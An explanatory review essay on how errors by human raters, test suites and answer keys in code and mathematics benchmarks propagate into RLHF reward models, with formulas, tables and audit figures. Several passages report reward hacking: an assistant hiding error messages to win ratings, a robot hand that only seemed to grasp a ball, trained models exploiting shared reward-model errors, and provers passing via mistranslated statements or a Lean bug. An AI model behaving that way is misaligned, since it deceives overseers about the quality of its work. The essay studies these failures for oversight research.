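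Wrong programs that pass the tests mostly distort the false rejection rate. If a sample has 50 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, and five of the wrong ones pass the tests, 55 programs will be labeled correct. A rater who rejects 5% of the correct programs and 60% of the wrong ones will reject, on average, 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 of those 55. The measured false rejection rate is then 10%, twice the true rate. The measured false acceptance rate may be too low, because it leaves out the five wrong programs that passed the tests, and these are probably harder for people to catch too.

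Liu, Xia and colleagues also found 18 defects in the reference solutions, equivalent to 11% of the tasks. Ten were logic errors, five were failures on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were programs that ran too slowly. One solution, meant to recognize valid dates, rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests detected the error. CodePrefBench's reference solutions could have similar faults, though its extensive tests should have exposed most of them.

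### Test suites that reject correct programs

Tests for larger projects can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a report of a problem and must change the code to pass hidden tests taken from the original human fix. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate task before it entered the benchmark in 2024, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

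The true figure appears to be higher. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation that the task didn't mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.
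- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One task is to make the tool pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the original programmer happened to write. A model that solves the problem without using that name fails the tests, and a rater who correctly approves its code would seem to have made a false acceptance.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks chosen because a good model struggled with them, so it can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, which would be 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 tasks outside that group had no flaws.

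OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, while engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. As this gap shows, an audit also relies on raters, who may disagree about whether a test is fair.

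### What METR's maintainers measured

A project's maintainers may reject a program even if it passes fair tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches (changes to a project's code) written by five AI models for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

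To allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. The baseline is rather uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, which give a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty.

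The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

1. The patch did not properly solve the reported problem.
2. It broke other code.
3. The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve the problem relatively often. With Claude Opus 4, more of the remaining objections were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

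The study doesn't measure rater error, because it has no verified answers to compare the maintainers' judgments with. When a maintainer rejects a working but verbose patch, the tests and the maintainer can both be right, because the tests cover behavior and the maintainer also has to look after the code for years. The first two reasons for rejection suggest that the tests missed a fault, but METR accepted the maintainers' judgments without checking them. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, so some of those objections may have been mistaken.

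The study also provides little evidence on valid patches that fail the tests. Maintainers reviewed failed patches on 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit. The models had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. All five models are now at least a year old.

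### Mistakes in mathematical answer keys

Answer keys for mathematics are not much more reliable, at least for difficult problems. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI, which runs it, at one point knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

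AI models are now good enough to find many such errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes another set of mathematics problems whose authors corrected four answers during testing, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. But researchers who recheck an answer only when a strong model disputes it will miss any mistake that the model also made.

Sometimes the key is only incomplete. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs but omits 9 and 2, which also work because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that includes this pair, and an AI judge told to trust the key marked the answer wrong.

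Ballon and colleagues edited 14.6% of the problems, many of them for formatting, and labeled 5.6% as unsuitable for checking against a key because they lacked a necessary picture or asked for a proof or an estimate. They then had two mathematicians examine 100 cases in which two AI judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. In 14 of these, the problem or the key was at fault. In the remaining cases, the older judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it did not recognize equal answers written differently. So even with a correct key, a poor program for comparing answers can mislabel them.

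Easier and more popular benchmarks also contain label errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised fifteen such benchmarks and found that these errors were pervasive and had hidden real failures by models.

When raters choose the better of two answers, the label they are scored against can also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mislabeled pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. In one pair, the task is to find the possible values of x² + 5x + 6 given that x² − 5x + 6 < 0. Since x lies strictly between 2 and 3, the values lie strictly between 20 and 30. The answer labeled as better wrongly includes 20, while the answer labeled as worse is correct. A careful rater would therefore be marked wrong on this pair, and a rater who missed the error might get credit.

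### Right answers with wrong derivations

Even a perfect answer key covers only the final answer. Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning, using competition problems with numerical answers from a benchmark called MathArena. They kept only solutions that ended in the correct answer and had their judges check the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the judges also required a valid proof. OpenAI's o3 had reached similar final-answer accuracy but lost almost 30%, and only 59.5% of its answers contained a correct proof.

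These figures depend on human judges, who probably make mistakes more often than the estimated 5% of the time, but their errors can't explain such a large difference between two models.

If 30% of the solutions that an answer key marks correct contain invalid reasoning, a rater who judges every derivation correctly will appear to have a false rejection rate of 30%. The same rater would appear much more accurate on Gemini's solutions than on o3's.

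### Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of problems that people or models had translated into Lean, and found several ways the translation can go wrong.

Some translation errors come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so the claim that (a − b) + b = a is false when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side equals 3. Other translations omit a condition or part of the question. Some contain conditions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can "prove" such a theorem without doing the intended mathematics.

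Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with formal evidence of a defect. These totals count several versions of the same collections, so dividing them by the roughly 10,000 statements wouldn't give an error rate. Defects can lower a prover's score or, when the translation is too weak, raise it. Two AI provers solved none of 20 statements with confirmed defects. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the proof turned out to be trivial.

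The software around Lean's kernel, its central proof checker, can fail too. A bug in Lean, since fixed, let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

Careful experts also mistranslate theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent papers into formal statements by hand, and reviewed every translation. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations (22%). For another seven, they found that the published theorem itself was false because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one.

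Browning and colleagues corrected these problems before releasing the collection and have learned of no further mistranslations since. By October 2026, AI systems had produced accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs are good evidence that the 40 statements are true, but a proven statement could still be weaker than the theorem in the paper.

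## What a reward model learns from raters' mistakes

In an experiment, researchers can find most of a rater's mistakes with a test suite or an answer key. Ordinary RLHF has no such check, so the reward model learns from the mistaken ratings along with the correct ones. The harm depends on how many mistakes raters make and whether they make them on the same items.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

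P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.41 gives 60%, and a lead of 2.94 gives 95%. The Elo ratings in the CriticGPT study follow the same curve on a different scale. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A single score is therefore not the probability that an answer is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

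To fit the model, developers adjust the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Suppose a share f of raters prefer A in a certain kind of pair, and the model gives A a probability of p. The average penalty per rating is

−f × log(p) − (1 − f) × log(1 − p)

A reward model's average log loss is lowest when its predicted probability that a rater prefers program A equals the fraction of raters who do. If 60% of raters prefer A, a prediction of 60% gives a loss of 0.67 and a prediction of 95% gives a loss of 1.23. The loss doesn't depend on which program works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that with a linear score, the fit is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as the rater's choice. With enough data, a well-fitted reward model will predict what raters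 choose, which matches what is correct only if raters choose correctly.

### Scattered and shared mistakes

In a hypothetical example, raters judge two large sets of program pairs, and each pair contains one correct program. Mistakes in the first set are scattered, so each rater has a 60% chance of choosing correctly on every pair. In the second set, raters share the same mistakes. On 60% of the pairs, 95% of raters choose the correct program, but on the other 40%, the wrong program has a bug that hardly anyone notices, and 95% of raters choose it.

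Raters' accuracy on the second set is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%, so a study that measured only accuracy would find almost no difference between the sets. A reward model would learn very different things from them:

| | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy | 60% | 59% |
| How often two raters agree | 52% | 90.5% |
| Reward model's confidence in its choice | 60% | 95% |
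| How often its choice is correct | 100% | 60% |

When raters' mistakes are scattered, the model's 60% confidence equals the chance that any one rating is right. The model's own choices are more accurate than that, because with enough ratings the correct program always comes out ahead.

When raters share the same mistakes, the reward model predicts that 95% of them will prefer one program in each pair. This prediction is accurate, but on 40% of the pairs the preferred program is the wrong one. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores, which put the program with the hidden bug ahead by 2.94 on those pairs. When mistakes are scattered, the correct program is ahead by only 0.41, so shared mistakes push the language model towards bugs about seven times as hard as scattered mistakes push it towards correct code. A company that judged its data by how often raters agree would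 also prefer the worse set, because raters agree more when they share mistakes.

Real ratings presumably contain both kinds of mistake. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the effect of scattered mistakes by training reward models on human preference data in which some of the preferred and rejected answers had been randomly swapped. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between the two answers in a small model, DeBERTa-v3-base, while the larger Gemma-2-2B required about 33%. In theory, swapping 25% should be enough to halve any gap. Gemma's gap therefore seems to have stayed larger than its data justified, perhaps because the model had partly memorized the labels. Even when the labels were pure noise, scores tended to rise with the length of the answer.

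### Hard to see or nearly equal

The Bradley-Terry model also treats an evenly split vote as evidence that two answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the difference in quality may be large but hard to notice. For example, only 3% of uninstructed code reviewers noticed a password going into a log file, so raters might well split evenly between a program with that flaw and one without it.

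Xing describes a rater's choice with three quantities:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is how much better A is on full consideration, β is how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and η is a default, such as a habit of preferring tidy code. With no default, raters choose A 60% of the time when the real difference is 0.4 and attention is 1, and also when the difference is 4 and attention is 0.1. A Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 0.4 in both cases. If attention is close to zero and the default strongly favors the wrong program, most raters make the same mistake.

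More ratings can determine the product of β and Δ, but not their individual values. Ratings also become much less useful as attention falls. Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 20 ratings when the product is 0.4, and more than 2,000 when it is 0.04.

When raters notice some faults more often than others, a reward model can reverse a ranking even if most raters are right about every pair. Suppose program A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's fault is obvious next to B. No three scores can reproduce all of these percentages. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores rank B above A and imply that raters would prefer B to A 53% of the time.

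Xing found more of this inconsistency in votes on Chatbot Arena, the website where people compare chatbots, than chance would produce (p = 0.008). The effect was small, and it could also come from combining different questions and voters. For most pairs of chatbots, a single score per model seems to be a good approximation.

Xing suggests recording how long raters take. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, which a single choice didn't. Recording them would probably help less with shared mistakes in code. A rater who doesn't notice a bug has no reason to hesitate, and the developers in CodePrefBench were confident even about the security flaws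 they missed.

### Why uncertainty estimates can miss shared mistakes

A reward model's predicted probability is the simplest measure of its uncertainty, but it can be 95% whether the raters are right or wrong.

Another method is to train an ensemble of several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five at Google and found that they helped. In one test, either a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of many summaries, and another model compared that pick with the starting model's summary. It preferred the pick 90% of the time with the most varied ensemble and 85.3% of the time with a single reward model.

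Language models trained against an ensemble of reward models still exploited errors its members shared. In a test of helpful conversation, about half of the trained model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Raters had shown no preference for lists, so this error came from the reward models. An error already in the ratings should be even harder to detect, because every member of the ensemble learns it from the same data.

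Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the problem mathematically. Suppose each judge's error consists of a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is independent for each judge. For J judges,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared variance doesn't appear in the second formula, so one panel can disagree more than another and still be more accurate. With five judges, a shared variance of 4 and an individual variance of 1, the error variance is 4.2 and the disagreement is only 0.8. If the judges share no errors and each has an individual variance of 4, the error variance falls to 0.8 but the disagreement rises to 3.2.

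They also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge rates a program two points too high, the scores are the same as if the program were two points better. To detect the error, somebody has to compare the scores with evidence from outside the panel.

One of their own tests used exact answers to grade-school mathematics problems as the outside evidence. A weak model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five AI judges scored them. On 120 test problems, the solution with the highest average score was correct 10% of the time. The results imply that at least one correct solution was available for about 37% of the problems, so the panel often missed correct solutions. The best single judge picked a correct solution 7.5% of the time, and no method of weighting the judges clearly beat the plain average. These results are limited evidence about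 stronger systems because the model that wrote the solutions was so weak.

Bayesian methods keep a range of plausible scores instead of a single one, and the range narrows as ratings accumulate. In the set with shared mistakes, the uncertainty around the 95% would be about 2 percentage points after 100 ratings of similar pairs and about 0.2 points after 10,000. The model would become more certain about what raters choose, including when they choose wrongly. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a Bayesian method was among the best calibrated of five in simulated control tasks, but the paper measured calibration against preference labels, so it couldn't have detected mistakes in them.

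Xing proves that a Bayesian prior doesn't solve the problem by itself, because many combinations of quality, attention and defaults can explain the same choices. A prior could help if it contained real information about where raters go wrong, but that information would have to come from outside the ratings.

Any of these estimates may still respond to a shared mistake by chance. For example, if programs with a hidden bug also look unusual, the members of an ensemble may disagree about them. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens often enough to be useful.

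### Testing confidence against the right answer

Code and mathematics make such an experiment possible:

1. Collect pairs of programs or derivations in which exactly one is correct, without telling the raters which.
2. Train a reward model on the raters' comparisons alone.
3. Have the reward model choose from new pairs, and record its confidence in each choice.
4. Use the verified truth to check whether its confidence matches how often it is right, both overall and at each level of difficulty.

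A separate group of raters should determine how difficult each pair is. The pairs that most of them get wrong are the most important to examine, and an ordinary scale from easy to hard might hide them.

For the last step, researchers can use the expected calibration error, which Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, apply to reward models. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and calculate

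calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. With shared mistakes, every prediction falls into one bin with a confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 60%, so the error is 35 points. With scattered mistakes it is 40 points, because the model is only 60% confident in choices that are always right.

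The measure treats excessive caution and excessive confidence alike, so it makes the more useful reward model look slightly worse. Researchers should also report whether a model's predictions are too high or too low. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which tests models that score the steps of a solution, includes a measure that counts only predictions above the true success rate.

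A low overall calibration error can also be misleading. Suppose developers use some verified answers to find that the model is right only 60% of the time when it is 95% confident, and they rescale its confidence to match. The calibration error for shared mistakes falls to zero. But the model is now 60% confident both on the ordinary pairs, where it is always right, and on the pairs with a hidden bug, where it is always wrong. The developers know how often the model fails, but they can't use its confidence to tell which pairs it gets wrong.

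### Partial tests from 2025 and 2026

*WildReward* (2026) comes close to this test. It trains reward models on real users' interactions with chatbots and measures their calibration on the labeled pairs in RM-Bench. The experiment used half of the pairs to fit a curve that converts score differences into confidence, then found a calibration error of only 2.76% on the other half. This kind of rescaling would hide the shared mistakes in the example. The result shows that score differences can be made to match accuracy on average, but finding groups of pairs on which the model is confidently wrong would require a breakdown by difficulty.

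Better reward models also tend to be better calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three models on RewardBench, another benchmark for reward models:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM-32B | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM-RgFT-32B | 90.9% | 5.2% |

GPT-4o and human reviewers verified the labels behind the calibration figures, so a mistake that both overlooked would count as the truth.

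Thies and colleagues found a similar relationship on RewardBench 2, where a reward model picks the best of four answers. The models with the lowest calibration errors tended to have high accuracy. The link was strongest with accuracy at spotting off-topic answers and judging safety, and weakest with accuracy in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a small slip can ruin an otherwise good answer, which makes a model's confidence less informative. That is plausible, but they compared each model's overall calibration with its accuracy in each category, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated any model was on mathematics alone.

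Other work plants mistakes so that the right answer is known. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a collection of code pairs, each with a working program and a copy containing a deliberate bug. The collection's creators removed comments that would have revealed the bug. *CAMEL* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B was right more often on these pairs when it was more confident, and likewise on pairs of correct and incorrect steps in mathematics. This suggests that a model's confidence can indicate whether its answer is correct. But Qwen3-14B is a general language model acting as a judge, so the experiment doesn't show how raters' mistakes in training data affect a model's confidence.

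Some papers use "calibration" of reward models to mean agreement with people. *CHARM* (2025) adjusts reward models to match Chatbot Arena scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that isolate features such as flattery and length, and found that the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Such tests can show where a reward model fails to match its raters' preferences, but a model that reproduced all the majority's choices, including the mistaken ones, would still pass.

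### How good are real votes?

Chatbot Arena's votes give some idea of the quality of real preference data. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. These "experts" didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. Their verdicts agreed with the original voters' 72.8% to 83.1% of the time:

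| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no single right answer, and most of the additional disagreement between experts and voters to mistakes by voters, such as overlooking factual errors. The additional disagreement is clear for Llama, where the experts agreed with each other far more than with the voters, but for GPT-3.5, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

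The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons. The first expert gave it a win rate of 89.4% against Llama, so someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with that expert about 89% of the time. The real voters agreed 72.8% of the time. They gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81.2%, so they picked Llama, the weaker model, more often than the experts did.

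The experts' fact-checking should have brought their verdicts closer to the truth, but those verdicts weren't themselves verified. The figures also don't show whether voters tended to make the same mistakes. If voters overlooked the same plausible falsehoods, a reward model trained on their votes would learn to score those falsehoods highly.

Careless voters add random errors. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of a set of Arena votes with random ones, and two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking, one up and one down. Zhao and colleagues note that such votes are hard to filter out because honest voters also disagree. They gave four committed students unlimited time to judge essay-like answers on qualities such as reasoning and organization, and agreement among the students was very low.

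### Modeling what raters can see

Developers might learn more from ratings if they knew what raters had failed to see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this mathematically. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. If the rater assumes no message means no error, an assistant that hides a failure gets a better rating than one that shows it.

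Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF will favor whatever looks best to the rater. If the resulting behavior isn't the best available, the AI must be making its work look better than it is, spending effort on a good impression, or both. The first problem appeared in practice when the students accepted more wrong programs after a model was trained for approval, although they could read all the code and were short of time rather than information.

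In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose linking each rating to what the rater believed had happened. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watching a video rewarded a robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what they believed could conclude that they wanted the ball grasped, and reward actual grasping instead.

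The same idea would work for code. Suppose a rater gives a program 10 points for being correct and 2 for being tidy. A tidy program with a hidden bug gets 12 points, because the rater believes it is correct. Ordinary RLHF would train the reward model to give this program 12 points. A developer who knew what the rater believed could work out that correctness is worth 10 and tidiness 2, and would then value the program at 2.

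This requires knowing both what raters believe and which programs are correct. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of large AI models might help to represent raters' beliefs, but their work is theoretical. Experiments with known bugs could supply some of this information. The Java reviewers, for instance, noticed an SQL injection far more often than an unchecked number, so approval from such reviewers is better evidence that a program has no SQL injection flaw than that it has no unchecked numbers.

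### Automatic checks and tasks that have none

Developers now often train models for code and mathematics on automatic checks instead of human ratings. In the basic version, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. Raters' mistakes no longer affect this part of the training, but mistakes in the tests and answer keys do.

Training a model on checked answers doesn't by itself make its confidence reliable. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions, rewarding it only for correctness. The model was right 63% of the time on one group of questions, with a calibration error of 36 points, and 43% of the time on another, with an error of 55 points. Nearly all of the error in both groups was overconfidence.

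Damani and colleagues at MIT designed a reward that also trains the model to be honest about its confidence. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time earns the most on average by stating 60%, which gives 0.36. Stating 95% gives 0.24. The model still gains from being right more often, because the best average reward is the square of its accuracy.

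The method works only if c records whether the answer is actually correct. If c recorded a rater's approval instead of the automatic check's result, the model would get the most reward by stating the probability that raters would approve. For a program with a bug that 95% of raters miss, it would state 95%.

The error rates measured in code and mathematics may not apply to tasks where developers still have to rely on raters. Raters can run a program or recalculate a sum, but they can't check a business plan or a summary of ten reports that way, so they may catch fewer errors in those. But many people know more about everyday writing than about Python libraries, and might judge it better.

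Some of these tasks also have no correct answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes ratings that serve as evidence about some fact from ratings that serve other roles, including one based on the raters' authority. If the task is to write a poem that readers enjoy, a reader's preference is close to being the right answer by definition, so the concept of a shared mistake hardly applies.

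Other tasks fall in between. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) reports that experts disagreed strongly about AI answers on mental health, most of all on suicide and self-harm. Differences between the answers accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ratings of how well they handled boundaries. Some of the experts may have overlooked something, but they also had different ideas of good care, so averaging their ratings could produce a score that none of them would defend.

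The results from code and mathematics should apply best to other tasks where a right answer exists but is hard to check, such as legal research, medical advice or reviewing an agent's long record of its work. These tasks also require a rater with limited time to notice a small flaw in plausible text. The exact error rates won't carry over, since they vary greatly even between kinds of bug, but a reward model should still learn raters' mistakes because it fits their choices in the same way whatever the subject.

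Researchers can test for shared mistakes outside code and mathematics on a small scale by planting flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries. If a reward model trained on ordinary ratings preferred the flawed summaries to sound ones with high confidence, that would be direct evidence of a shared mistake. The test can cover only the kinds of flaw its designers think to plant.
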